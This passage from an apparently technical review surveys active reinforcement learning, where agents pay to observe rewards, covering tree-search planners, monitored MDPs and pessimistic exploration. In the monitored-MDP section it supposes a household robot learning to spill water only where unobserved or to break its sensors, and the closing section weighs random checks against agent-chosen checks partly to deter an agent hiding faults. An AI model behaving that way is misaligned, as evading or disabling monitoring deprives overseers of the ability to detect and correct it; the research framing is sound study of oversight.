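| Clips expected to beat the best rating so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
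| IDRL, with candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, with candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The other methods spread their queries along the whole corridor. IDRL first queried clips near the start, then clips farther along as its policy improved. It learned much better policies, though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

The improvement takes a lot of computation. A full run with the swimming robot took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. On eight standard control tasks, where the agent learned from 1,400 comparisons between clips, IDRL did better on average but worse than random choice on a few tasks.

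IDRL also assumes that an agent loses little by moving around the environment and that only the final policy counts, whereas an active RL agent loses reward whenever it takes a detour to ask a question. Because IDRL learns only what matters in one environment, its reward model may work poorly in another. *CRED* (2026) chooses both the environment and the behaviour that people compare, and reports more accurate reward models from fewer questions than earlier methods.

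### Newer methods

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to demonstrations. The agent picks a starting state, and a human expert shows it what to do from there. It picks the state where a demonstration should reveal most about where its current policy goes wrong. Once the agent knows that one action is better than another, it can stop asking about that choice, even if it's still unsure of the exact rewards.

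An earlier method collects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, and Bajgar and colleagues show that it can get stuck. One of their test environments has a jail that the agent can't leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert acts at random, and the method may keep collecting demonstrations in the jail forever.

For agents that learn from stored data, Chaudhari and colleagues searched small environments for the sets of reward labels that led to the best policies. These labels covered states along the best paths, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a random slip, and traps. Labelling traps matters early because the learning method fills in missing rewards, usually with zero, so an unlabelled trap can look harmless.

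Simple rules for choosing which states to label did well in some environments and badly in others. In one, two rooms are joined by a doorway that appears rarely in the data. With half the states labelled, choosing states uniformly at random gave an average return of 0.7 out of 1, while favouring the most frequently visited states gave 0.2. In another, with a path beside a cliff, uniform choice gave an average return of about −1,236, while favouring frequently visited states gave −166.

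*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) proves a bound on how far a policy learned from stored data can fall short of the best one. Labels can reduce only the part of the bound that depends on the agent's uncertainty about rewards in the states the best policy visits. The agent doesn't know the best policy, so the paper's method, SURE, uses the agent's current estimates instead. It scores each stored step by multiplying the agent's uncertainty about the reward by a measure of how readily the step leads to states that currently look valuable.

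The table shows the percentage of states each method had to label to reach 95% of the return achieved with every reward labelled. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues adapted IDRL to work with stored data.

| Task | SURE | IDRL | Uncertainty alone | Reachability alone | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.96 | 1.46 | 2.25 |
| Large maze | 0.15 | 0.64 | 2.79 | 2.51 | 2.88 |
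| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 0.71 | 6.18 | 2.49 | 4.10 | 7.06 |

IDRL came second in both mazes but did little better than random choice on the running robot. Zhang and colleagues explain that IDRL needs good estimates of how policies differ in return, which are harder to get from a few labels when the robot's state has many dimensions.

How much the choice of labels matters also depends on how good the policy has to be. To reach 80% of the full return on the running robot, SURE had to label 0.30% of the states, and random choice had to label 0.36%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several active methods for learning from human preferences. Across all its tasks, the methods led to similar policies, which did as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true rewards.

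## Can tree search plan which rewards to buy?

Tree search can plan an agent's queries together with its other actions by simulating what the agent would learn and how it would then behave. With unlimited simulations, it finds the best plan. Schulze and Evans built a method on this idea. Their method, run with a realistic number of simulations, beat simpler rules on small tasks with short horizons but lost to one of them on longer tasks.

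### Making beliefs part of the state

Planning normally requires a known environment, and an active RL agent doesn't know its rewards. But it can work out how each possible label would change its beliefs. If the state includes those beliefs, the enlarged problem is fully known, and the agent can plan in it.

This enlarged problem is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) pairs each state of the environment with the history of what the agent has seen, which determines the agent's posterior. The probability of each next state is an average over the environments the agent considers possible, weighted by the posterior. The best policy in the BAMDP is "Bayes-optimal", meaning no other policy earns more on average if the agent's prior is right.

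Schulze and Evans show that active RL fits this format with one small change. The agent updates its beliefs about rewards when it sees a label and leaves them unchanged when it sees the blank, ⊥. The difference in value between querying an action's reward and not querying it is therefore

Q(query) − Q(no query) = E[V(s′, b_label)] − E[V(s′, b_⊥)] − c.

V is the most the agent can expect to earn from then on, s′ is the next state, and b_label and b_⊥ are the agent's beliefs after a label and after a blank. The first two terms together give the value of information, so the sum includes both the benefit of a query and its cost.

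In Schulze and Evans's bandit tests, each query costs 0.5 and the agent starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) belief about each arm, so it expects 0.5 from either. A label of 1 raises its estimate for that arm to 0.75, while a label of 0 lowers it to 0.25 and makes the agent switch to the other arm, which it still values at 0.5. After one label, it therefore expects 0.625 per round. Over 15 rounds, querying once at the start earns an expected 8.75 after subtracting the query cost, compared with 7.5 for never querying. The two plans break even at five rounds.

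Larger problems have far too many possible beliefs to list, so the agent has to sample possible futures instead.

### BAMCP step by step

Monte-Carlo tree search estimates the value of each action by simulating many futures and storing the results in a tree whose root is the present situation. Guez and colleagues' version for BAMDPs is Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP). Before every real action, the agent runs thousands of simulations. Each one starts by drawing a single environment from the posterior and then has four stages:

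1. **Selection.** At a node n that is already in the tree, the simulation takes the action a with the highest Q(n, a) + u√(log N(n) / N(n, a)). Q is the action's average return so far, N(n) counts visits to the node, N(n, a) counts the times the simulations took that action there, and u controls how much the search explores.
2. **Expansion.** When the simulation reaches a situation that isn't in the tree, it adds one node.
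3. **Rollout.** A fast rule chooses the remaining actions without adding nodes. In BAMCP this rule is a Q-learner, a kind of temporal-difference learner, which trains on the agent's real experience.
4. **Backup.** The algorithm adds up the return and updates the averages at every node along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root, observes the result, updates its posterior and searches again.

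Drawing the environment only once per simulation avoids applying Bayes' rule at every node. The averages are still correct because the tree sorts the sampled environments by the observations they produce. Suppose an arm is equally likely to pay off with probability 0.2 or 0.8. Of 1,000 simulations that query it, about 500 use each probability. The label is 1 in about 400 of the simulations that use 0.8 and about 100 of those that use 0.2. So about 80% of the simulations that continue from that label use 0.8, which matches Bayes' rule. Guez and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

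BAMCP samples only the parts of the environment that a simulation visits, which made the search 35 times faster on a maze with 264 states. In that maze, where rewards were free to observe, BAMCP earned 965 and the next-best method earned 818.

For active RL, Schulze and Evans sample rewards as well as dynamics in the simulations, and the simulated agent can take each action with or without a query. If it doesn't query, the backup still includes the reward, but the agent never sees it. If it queries, the backup subtracts c and the tree branches on the observed reward. Rollouts never query, because BAMCP's rollout rule couldn't use the observation.

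The extra branches make the tree much larger. In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, an unqueried pull leads to one new situation and a queried pull to two, so each round has six branches, compared with four in an ordinary bandit. Over 15 rounds, there are about 470 billion possible sequences instead of 1.1 billion.

### Why BAMCP asks too little

Schulze and Evans found that BAMCP queries far too rarely, and they explain this by a vicious circle. The rollout's Q-learner can learn only from rewards observed through real queries, and the agent makes real queries only if simulated ones seem worthwhile. A simulated query is worthwhile only if the rest of the simulation uses the answer, which an untrained rollout doesn't do. Even if one simulated arm has just given a reward ten times out of ten, the rollout is just as likely to choose the other arm.

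In the bandit example, a rollout that picks arms at random earns 0.5 per round whatever the label was. The query therefore seems to be worth 0.5 less than an unqueried pull, which is its full cost, however long the task is. If the simulated agent instead acts on the label in a fraction f of the later rounds and picks at random in the rest, the query adds 0.125f per later round. It then appears worthwhile only if f is above 29% with 15 rounds left, or above 80% with six left.

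The tree can eventually correct the rollouts, because the selection rule uses labels once the relevant nodes exist. But that rule sends few simulations into branches that look bad, so the tree grows slowly in the branches where the agent needs it.

BAMCP has the same weakness when observing rewards is free. Schulze and Evans tested it on the Double-Loop, an environment with two loops of L steps each, where the best policy is to complete the left loop. The agent knows the rewards but not where its actions lead. Earlier studies had reported excellent results for L = 4. With 10,000 simulations per step, performance fell rapidly as the loops got longer, until it was no better than a simple Q-learner's. Exploring an unfamiliar loop is worthwhile because the agent can repeat it many times if it turns out to be good. A search that doesn't simulate the repetition doesn't account for this benefit.

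### Rollouts that learn

BAMCP++, Schulze and Evans's improved algorithm, makes two changes. The first, delayed tree expansion, runs several rollouts from a new node before the selection rule starts choosing among that node's actions, because single rollouts are very noisy. Even if every reward were a fair coin toss, the total over 15 rounds would have a standard deviation of 1.9, larger than the 1.25 that a query gains in the example. One unlucky rollout could therefore make the search neglect a good query for a long time.

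The second change, episodic rollouts, breaks the vicious circle. Each simulation gets its own copy of the Q-learner, which starts with what the agent has learned from real labels and then learns from the labels in that simulation. The rollout chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

For example, suppose both arms start with an estimate of 0.5 and each label moves an estimate halfway towards the observed reward. After a simulated label of 1, the estimates are 0.75 and 0.5. If the rollout then picks the arm with the higher estimate 92% of the time, the query appears to gain about 0.98 over 15 rounds. This is much closer to the true gain of 1.25 than the loss of 0.5 estimated with random rollouts. However, each rollout takes longer to compute.

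### Results on small tasks

Schulze and Evans first compared the two algorithms on the same bandit, whose arms give a reward with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The task lasted up to 40 rounds, and both algorithms used 200,000 simulations. The Bayes-optimal return is hard to compute, so the benchmark was the return of an agent that always pulls the better arm, minus the cost of up to three queries. Over 20 rounds, this benchmark is 14.5 with three queries, while random choice would earn 10.

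BAMCP++ came close to this benchmark on most tasks longer than 15 rounds, while BAMCP did little better than random choice. A Bayes-optimal agent would certainly query in the first few rounds of a 30-round or 50-round task, but BAMCP almost never queried in the 30-round task and rarely did in the 50-round one.

BAMCP++ also queried too little on shorter tasks. It did poorly on a 12-round task, where a Bayes-optimal agent would query. With 15 rounds, the search still valued a first pull without a query above one with a query after 100,000 simulations. Schulze and Evans explain that an agent with few rounds left has to act almost perfectly after a query to make up for its cost. Most simulated futures that begin with a query contain later mistakes, so the search needs very many samples to find the good ones.

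They then tried a three-state version of Late Fork, the corridor with a choice at the end. Over 50 runs, BAMCP++ earned close to the maximum return when the task lasted more than 17 episodes. With 20 episodes, it sometimes queried at the fork but never in the corridor, as a Bayes-optimal agent would. Nobody had programmed this pattern into the agent, although it knew which steps offered only one action even when it didn't know where its actions led.

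### Larger tasks and longer horizons

The main experiment compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learners. One used First-N, which queries each action in each state the first N times, and the other used MCCH, the mind-changing cost heuristic. Every query cost 0.5. The table shows average returns on 25 random tasks with five states and three actions, and on forks of two sizes lasting 30 or 50 episodes.

| Task | BAMCP++ | MCCH | First-N |
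|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late Fork, smaller, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Late Fork, larger, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Early Fork, smaller, 30 episodes | 25.9 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Early Fork, larger, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Late Fork, smaller, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| Late Fork, larger, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
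| Early Fork, smaller, 50 episodes | 41.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Early Fork, larger, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

On the random tasks, BAMCP++ earned more than the other methods without querying more, which suggests that it chose its queries better. Its returns also varied less, with a standard deviation of 8.8 compared with 16 for First-N and 17 for MCCH.

The comparison was uneven. Schulze and Evans tuned BAMCP++ and First-N on random tasks and kept the same settings for the forks. They retuned MCCH for every row of the table, but it still beat BAMCP++ only in the last one. BAMCP++ also had an advantage on the random tasks because its prior was the distribution that generated them. The Q-learners had no prior, so this may explain some of BAMCP++'s lead over First-N. On the forks, BAMCP++ kept the same prior, which no longer matched the task.

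BAMCP++ won on all four forks with 30 episodes, and First-N won on all four with 50. An agent could earn at most 1 per episode. On the larger Early Fork, BAMCP++ earned 79% of this maximum over 30 episodes but only 66% over 50, while First-N's share rose from 79% to 86%.

Schulze and Evans attribute the decline to the size of the search. The larger Early Fork has ten states and five steps per episode, so 50 episodes amount to 250 steps, but BAMCP++ had no more simulations per step than on the shorter tasks. A longer horizon makes it harder for the search to discover the value of labels, even though labels are more valuable when there are more episodes in which to use them. First-N benefits from a longer task because it makes its wasteful queries only once and then uses what it learned in the remaining episodes.

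### The guarantee in the limit

Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's value estimates converge to the Bayes-optimal values, up to a chosen numerical precision, as the number of simulations grows without limit. Schulze and Evans change the rollouts but keep this guarantee, because the tree eventually covers every situation and the rollouts no longer affect the estimates. The theorem doesn't establish whether 200,000 simulations are enough.

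Slow convergence sometimes does little harm. Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on a choice between an arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain arm. BAMCP converged slowly when the two arms were nearly tied. In one such case, the uncertain arm was worth 10.088 in total and the safe arm 10.0836, so choosing the wrong arm would lose 0.04% of the return, compared with 14% for failing to query in the 15-round bandit.

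In the worst case, the search can take impractically long. BAMCP's selection rule comes from an algorithm called UCT, which has no useful bound on how long it can keep choosing badly. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects and extends a 2007 proof of this by Coquelin and Munos. Its example is a chain of decisions. At each one, the agent can either continue or stop and collect a reward, which is smaller the further the agent has gone. The agent gets the full reward of 1 only if it continues to the end. For a chain of 25 decisions, the paper's formula implies that UCT needs a number of simulations with more than a billion billion digits, although there are only about 34 million paths to check.

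Few real tasks are this perverse, but a query creates a mild form of the same problem because the agent incurs the query cost immediately and benefits only if it then acts well for many steps. Guez and colleagues also point out that UCT tries to earn reward during its simulations, which has no real benefit. A rule that aimed only to identify the best action might suit planning better.

### Later planners

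In most later planners for problems where observation has a cost, the agent chooses when to observe its state, not its reward. In their 2025 review of related work, Gao and colleagues list four works that focus on hidden rewards. Of these, only the 2018 paper by Schulze and Evans is based on tree search.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) adapts BAMCP to tasks defined by logical rules, such as reaching a goal while always avoiding some danger. In small environments, its rollouts still follow a Q-learner trained on real experience, the design that made BAMCP query too little. The vicious circle doesn't arise here because the agent observes rewards at no cost.

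Planners that can measure the state at a cost can make the same mistake as BAMCP. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, used a task in which an action leads to a good state 80% of the time and a bad one otherwise. The agent can't tell them apart without measuring, but if it finds itself in the bad state, it can go back and try again. Measuring is worthwhile at any cost up to 0.16. At a cost of 0.10, the best policy earns 0.875 on average. A planner based on POMCP, a tree search for partly hidden states, ran 25,000 rollouts per step but never measured in the final episodes, and earned 0.81. Krale and colleagues' method earned 0.86, but it too stopped measuring at some costs where measuring was still worthwhile.

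Their method chooses an action as if all uncertainty were about to disappear, and only then decides whether to measure. This saves computation, and they prove that the total loss is at most the cost of measuring at every step. But the method would suit active RL poorly, because the agent would never pull an arm that looks worse in order to query its reward.

*Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the extra branching. If the agent thinks it could be in any of ten states, and has four actions and five possible observations, expanding a node adds 220 more when it can pay to see the state and only 20 when it can't. Once the agent pays, it knows its state exactly, so many branches lead to the same few beliefs. Avalos and colleagues store each of these beliefs once, which turns the tree into a graph. A noisy reward label leaves the agent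 uncertain, so fewer branches lead to the same belief. Some still do, because the order of labels doesn't matter, but Guez and colleagues found only a marginal improvement when they merged equivalent histories in BAMCP.

Among later tests, the one in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) is closest to active RL. The agent pulls arms that produce items, such as research papers of different types, and earns each item's value without seeing it. Instead of pulling an arm, it can ask one of several teachers which of two items is better. Teachers differ in query cost and accuracy, and the agent plans with POMCPOW, a descendant of POMCP. Unlike in active RL, the agent gives up a turn to query, and it learns how two items compare rather than the reward of its current action.

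On 20 paper-recommendation tasks of 1,000 steps each, the planner earned more than agents that explored at random for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. It queried teachers less as their cost rose. Rollouts that always pulled the arm that looked best under the simulated beliefs worked better than random ones, which fits Schulze and Evans's explanation of why BAMCP fails.

The planner did less well in a simulated vaccine trial, where the teachers were tests for COVID-19. An agent that never ran a test and chose at random among the vaccines and no vaccination earned slightly more, although it never found out which vaccine was best. Freedman and colleagues think the cost of testing explains this. The fees were at most 0.31 per test, but each test also used up a turn that would have earned about 6 on average. Like BAMCP++, their planner is guaranteed to find the best action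 only as the number of simulations approaches infinity, and they leave bounds for a finite number as an open problem.

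## What if the agent cannot simply buy a reward when it wants one?

In active RL, the agent can always see a reward by accepting a cost. In many real tasks, it first has to do something, such as walk to a room with a camera or wait for a person to come home, and it may be unable to see some rewards at all.

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that gets its rewards from its owner and from sensors around the house. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill is still bad, but the robot gets no feedback, and the floor may be dry by the time the owner returns. A robot that treated a lack of feedback as approval could learn to spill water only where nobody would notice, or to break the sensors.

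### A monitor with its own states

A monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP) adds a second process, the monitor, to an ordinary MDP. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent observes the reward from the ordinary MDP. For the robot, the monitor's state might include whether the owner is home and which sensors are working.

At each step, the agent observes the states of the environment and the monitor, and chooses an action for each. The environment generates a reward, rᴱ, but the agent sees either that number or the blank, ⊥. The monitor generates a separate reward, rᴹ, which the agent always sees and which is usually a cost. The agent's goal is to maximize the discounted sum of both,

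Σₜ γ^(t−1) (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ),

where γ is the discount factor.

The agent's actions in the environment can change the monitor's state, as when the robot enters a room with a camera. But the monitor's state never affects the environment reward. If a spill gives a reward of −1 while the owner is watching, it also gives −1 when the owner is out, so the agent can still use what it learned under supervision when it is unsupervised.

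Active RL is the special case of a Mon-MDP in which the monitor has a single state and two actions, "ask" and "don't ask". Asking always costs c and reveals the reward. In other Mon-MDPs, a request can fail, or the agent may have no ask action. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) tests agents on the ask monitor and three harder ones.

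| Monitor | How the agent gets to see rewards | Monitor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | It chooses "ask" | −0.2 per request |
| Button | It pushes a button, and the monitor stays on until it pushes the button again | −0.2 per step while on, and −2 for collecting a coin with the monitor on |
| Random experts | It picks the one expert out of four who is available at that step | −0.2 for the right expert, +0.001 for a wrong one |
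| Level up | It takes the right monitor action at each level until it reaches the top | −0.2 per action, 0 for doing nothing |

In the last of these, a wrong action sends the agent back to level 1. With three levels, an agent that follows the correct sequence gets from the bottom to the top in two steps, at a cost of 0.4. An agent that picks monitor actions at random needs 16 steps on average, at a cost of 2.4.

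### What to do with a blank

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues show that how an agent records a reward it didn't see can change what it learns to do. In their example, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can ask to see its rewards for free. A round trip between A and B earns 2 in one direction and −10 in the other. A round trip between B and C earns 1 and −1. An agent that records unseen rewards as 0 asks to see only the positive ones, so it values the A–B trip at 2 and the B–C trip at 1. It therefore travels between A and B, losing 8 on each round trip.

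An agent that ignores every step where it doesn't see the reward learns only from monitored steps. In a small grid where asking to see the reward cost 0.2, such an agent never stopped asking. When a button in the grid controlled the monitor instead, the agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

A reward model fixes both faults. The agent keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average when it doesn't see the reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a reward model can reach an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any combined state of environment and monitor to any other, every environment reward must be visible in at least some circumstances, and the monitor must never show a false reward. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action,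 which an optimistic agent doesn't do.

### The corridor with two coins

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling illustrate the problem with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts one step from the small coin. It earns the reward for any coin it collects, but it sees that reward only if it has first pushed a costly button.

Suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and the large coin is four steps from the start. Pushing the button takes one step and costs 0.2. The discount factor is 0.99, and the episode ends when the agent takes a coin. An optimistic agent initially assumes that both coins are worth 1.

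| Plan | Return the agent expects | Actual return | Does it see the coin's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coin, no button | 1.00 | 0.10 | No |
| Large coin, no button | 0.97 | 0.97 | No |
| Button, then small coin | 0.79 | −0.10 | Yes |
| Button, then large coin | 0.76 | 0.76 | Yes |

The agent takes the small coin, sees a blank and still believes the coin is worth 1, so it does the same in the next episode. Over 1,000 episodes it earns 100 but could have earned 970. It could have learned both coins' values by pushing the button in two episodes, once for each coin, and would have earned only about 1.3 less in those episodes than by taking the large coin twice without the button.

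A reward model doesn't help here, because the agent never gets any data about the coins. More feedback from the other cells doesn't help either. In another version of the corridor, every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin. The agent still takes the small coin, since that ends the penalties soonest.

### Directed exploration

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling's solution is to choose where to explore without using reward estimates at all. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each combined state of environment and monitor. The pair it has tried least becomes its goal, and it computes

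β = log t / (number of times it has tried the goal pair),

where t is the number of steps so far. If β is above a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The agent uses a second kind of value function, the successor-function or S-function, to find its way. For a goal g, S_g(s, a) is the discounted number of times the agent will reach g if it takes action a in state s and then keeps heading for g. The agent learns this in the same way as an ordinary value function, but with a "reward" of 1 when it takes the goal action in the goal state and 0 at every other step. It always knows whether it has done that, so it can learn the S-function even when the environment's rewards are blank. In the corridor, pushing the button soon becomes the goal. The S-function's value falls by 1% with each step away from the button, so the agent can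 reach the button by following the rising values, whatever it believes about the coins.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling prove that such an agent tries every pair infinitely often, while the share of its time that it spends exploring shrinks to zero. Their limit on that share is

K × D × (log t/β̄ + 1)/t,

where K is the number of pairs, D is the most steps it takes on average to reach any goal, and β̄ is the threshold. With 24 pairs, a D of 10 and the threshold of 0.01 that they used in their tests, the limit is about 4% after 10 million steps. After 40,000 steps it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

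One study compared directed exploration with pure optimism, ε-greedy and three methods that favour rarely tried actions. It used eight small environments, with an observation cost of 0.2 and 100 runs per setting. Pure optimism worked very well when every reward was visible and nothing was random. With a monitor, only directed exploration found the optimal behaviour in the vast majority of runs. Its lead was not significant in River Swim, where a current often pushes the agent away from the larger reward.

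These scores come from separate tests after learning, so they exclude the costs the agent incurred while learning. In a 6×6 grid with the ask monitor, the directed agent observed about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps, at a total cost of about 1,500. The maximum return in one episode of that task is 1, so an active RL agent, whose return includes its query costs, would need more than 1,500 perfect episodes to offset that cost. The agent also explores for a long time. In one 40,000-step run of River Swim with a button, it had tried its least-tried pair 374 times and would have kept exploring until that count reached about 1,060.

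### Rewards the agent can never see

Directed exploration relies on the agent being able to see every reward under some circumstances. The agent may not be able to if the sensors don't cover the whole house or the supervisor never works in the evening.

A Mon-MDP is unsolvable if no single policy is best for every set of unseen rewards consistent with what the agent can observe. If the agent can't avoid a state-action, not seeing its reward doesn't make the problem unsolvable. If the monitor never shows any reward, any policy might be the best one and the problem is hopeless.

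For unsolvable problems, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues proposed that the agent should aim for the minimax-optimal policy, which is the one that would be best if every reward the agent can never see had the lowest possible value. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* presents the first algorithm designed to find this policy. In that paper's example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never see, which could be another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The minimax-optimal policy is to go up to the gold, even if the chest is on the left. When the agent can see every reward, the minimax-optimal policy is the same as the optimal one.

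### The three parts of Monitored MBIE-EB

The paper's algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, has to distinguish rewards the agent can never see from those it hasn't seen yet. It builds on model-based interval estimation with an exploration bonus (MBIE-EB), an optimistic method for ordinary MDPs. MBIE-EB estimates the rewards and dynamics from experience, adds to each reward a bonus that shrinks as the agent gathers data, and plans as if the inflated rewards were real.

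The first change is to give each unknown its own bonus. The planning reward becomes

r̄ᴱ + r̄ᴹ + βᴱ/√Nᴱ + βᴹ/√Nᴹ + β/√N,

where r̄ᴱ and r̄ᴹ are the average environment and monitor rewards seen so far, and the three β's are constants. Nᴹ counts how often the agent has taken the monitor action in that monitor state, and N does the same for the combined state and action. Nᴱ counts only the times the agent saw the environment reward. If it can never see that reward, Nᴱ never grows, so its bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps going back to look.

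The second change prevents this by replacing optimism with pessimism. Until the agent has seen an environment reward, it assumes that reward has the lowest possible value and leaves out the bonus for it. But the agent may then avoid rewards that it could have seen with a little effort.

The third change is to set aside some episodes just for observing. In these, the agent ignores its normal rewards and plans to see ones it has never seen. After N failed attempts in a given combined state and action, the highest plausible chance of success is

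1 − e^(−b/N),

where b is a constant that sets how confident the agent wants to be. With b = 3, this is 26% after 10 failures, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000, so the agent gradually loses interest. In practice, the number of observing episodes grows as the logarithm of the total. With natural logarithms, that would be about 7 in the first 1,000 episodes.

The main test was a grid called Bottleneck, with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and some cells whose reward of −10 the agent could never see. A button turned on the monitor, which subtracted 0.2 from the agent's reward at each step. Over 30 runs, Monitored MBIE-EB learned to reach the chest while avoiding the unseen penalties. Directed exploration didn't learn this, because its reward model started with random guesses for those cells and never got data to correct them. Starting with pessimistic guesses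 would eventually have fixed this.

When the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was on, Monitored MBIE-EB still found the minimax-optimal policy, but much more slowly. At that rate, the agent needs an average of 20 monitored visits to see a reward once, which costs 4 in monitoring fees. Knowing in advance how the monitor worked reduced the number of steps by about 30%. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than directed exploration on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. The benchmarks included all the environments from the directed exploration tests.

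Let ρ be the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* also proves that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal policy grows at most in proportion to 1/ρ, and that no algorithm can have an essentially better dependence on ρ.

### Guessing rewards from similar situations

All these methods keep a separate record for every state, so they can learn nothing about a reward they never see. A neural network can estimate an unseen reward from similar states. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tests this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room with more than a billion billion possible states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. A network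 trained on the rewards the robot has seen predicts the rest.

In one experiment, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. This makes the problem formally unsolvable, because the robot can't rule out from what it sees that watering is bad in the right half. But the plants looked the same in both halves, and the robot learned to water them properly in both.

The same ability caused trouble when Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus earned −1, but the robot never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though the two looked different. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization.

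In the version published in 2026, Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure overgeneralization by dividing the reward model's average squared error on unseen rewards by its error on seen ones. The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and more than 2 billion with them. The second ratio is so large mainly because the model's error on seen rewards was almost zero. Predicting 1 for a cactus when the true reward is −1 gives a squared error of only 4.

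To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Their method repeatedly samples ten of them and improves the policy against the average of the k most pessimistic. Suppose eight models predict a reward of 1 for watering an unfamiliar plant and two predict −1. The average is 0.6 across all ten and 0.2 across the lowest five, so the robot should water the plant in both cases. With k = 1, it uses only a prediction of −1 and leaves the plant alone.

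The final experiment put both plants and cacti in the monitored half and added unfamiliar plants to the other half. With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode. With k = 5 or k = 1, it was more cautious and watered that type only about 0.8 times per episode, but it watered the ordinary plants in the unmonitored half about 16% more often.

### When pessimism is too costly

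Planning for the worst case doesn't account for how likely that case is. With the Bottleneck values for the snake, gold and chest, going left is better on average than taking the gold if the chance of a snake is below about 8%. At a 1% chance, going left is worth 0.89 on average, compared with 0.1 for the gold, but the minimax-optimal policy still takes the gold.

The Bottleneck test doesn't measure this loss, because the unseen rewards there really were the worst possible. The half-monitored room would be a harder test. A minimax-optimal robot would treat every step in the right half as having a reward of −1, so it would stay on the left and let half of the plants dry out. The neural network did far better because it treated similar plants as having similar needs, though this also led it to water the cacti.

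The agent's caution also depends on the lowest reward the designer allows for. If the agent has to cross one unmonitored cell to reach a reward of 5, it will cross when that minimum is −1 but not when it is −10. A designer who sets a very low minimum to be safe may end up with an agent that avoids every unmonitored place.

Pessimism does less harm if the agent can try things out under supervision first. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest the household robot could experiment while its owner is home and act cautiously when the owner is out. This works only for actions the owner can sometimes see.

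The agent may also give up on a reward that is merely hard to see. If a monitor shows a reward 5% of the time, the chance of 59 blanks in a row is less than 5%, so an agent might reasonably stop looking after that many. But if the monitor shows it 1% of the time, the chance is more than half, and an agent that stopped there would go on assuming the worst about a reward it could have seen. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* leaves a better stopping rule to future work.

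## Who should choose what is checked, the agent or the overseer?

In active RL, the agent chooses which of its actions the overseer checks. The overseer could instead choose, for example at random, or combine random checks with the agent's requests. Requests are good at catching errors the agent suspects. Random checks also catch errors it doesn't suspect, let the overseer estimate how often it goes wrong, and may discourage it from hiding faults. An overseer who wants all these benefits should reserve some checks for random selection and leave the rest to the agent.

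### The case for letting the agent ask

An agent can know things about its own situation that the overseer doesn't. Krueger and colleagues point out that the agent can use its knowledge of the dynamics to query the rewards that matter most for improving its policy. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 actions are in unfamiliar situations. If the agent recognises these situations, it can query all 50 actions. An overseer who picks 50 of the 1,000 actions at random will check an average of only 2.5 of the unfamiliar ones.

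Some gaps also become noticeable only after work begins. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave AI agents a tool for asking about them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could see only the task description. A reviewer who read only the description would probably miss many of the same gaps.

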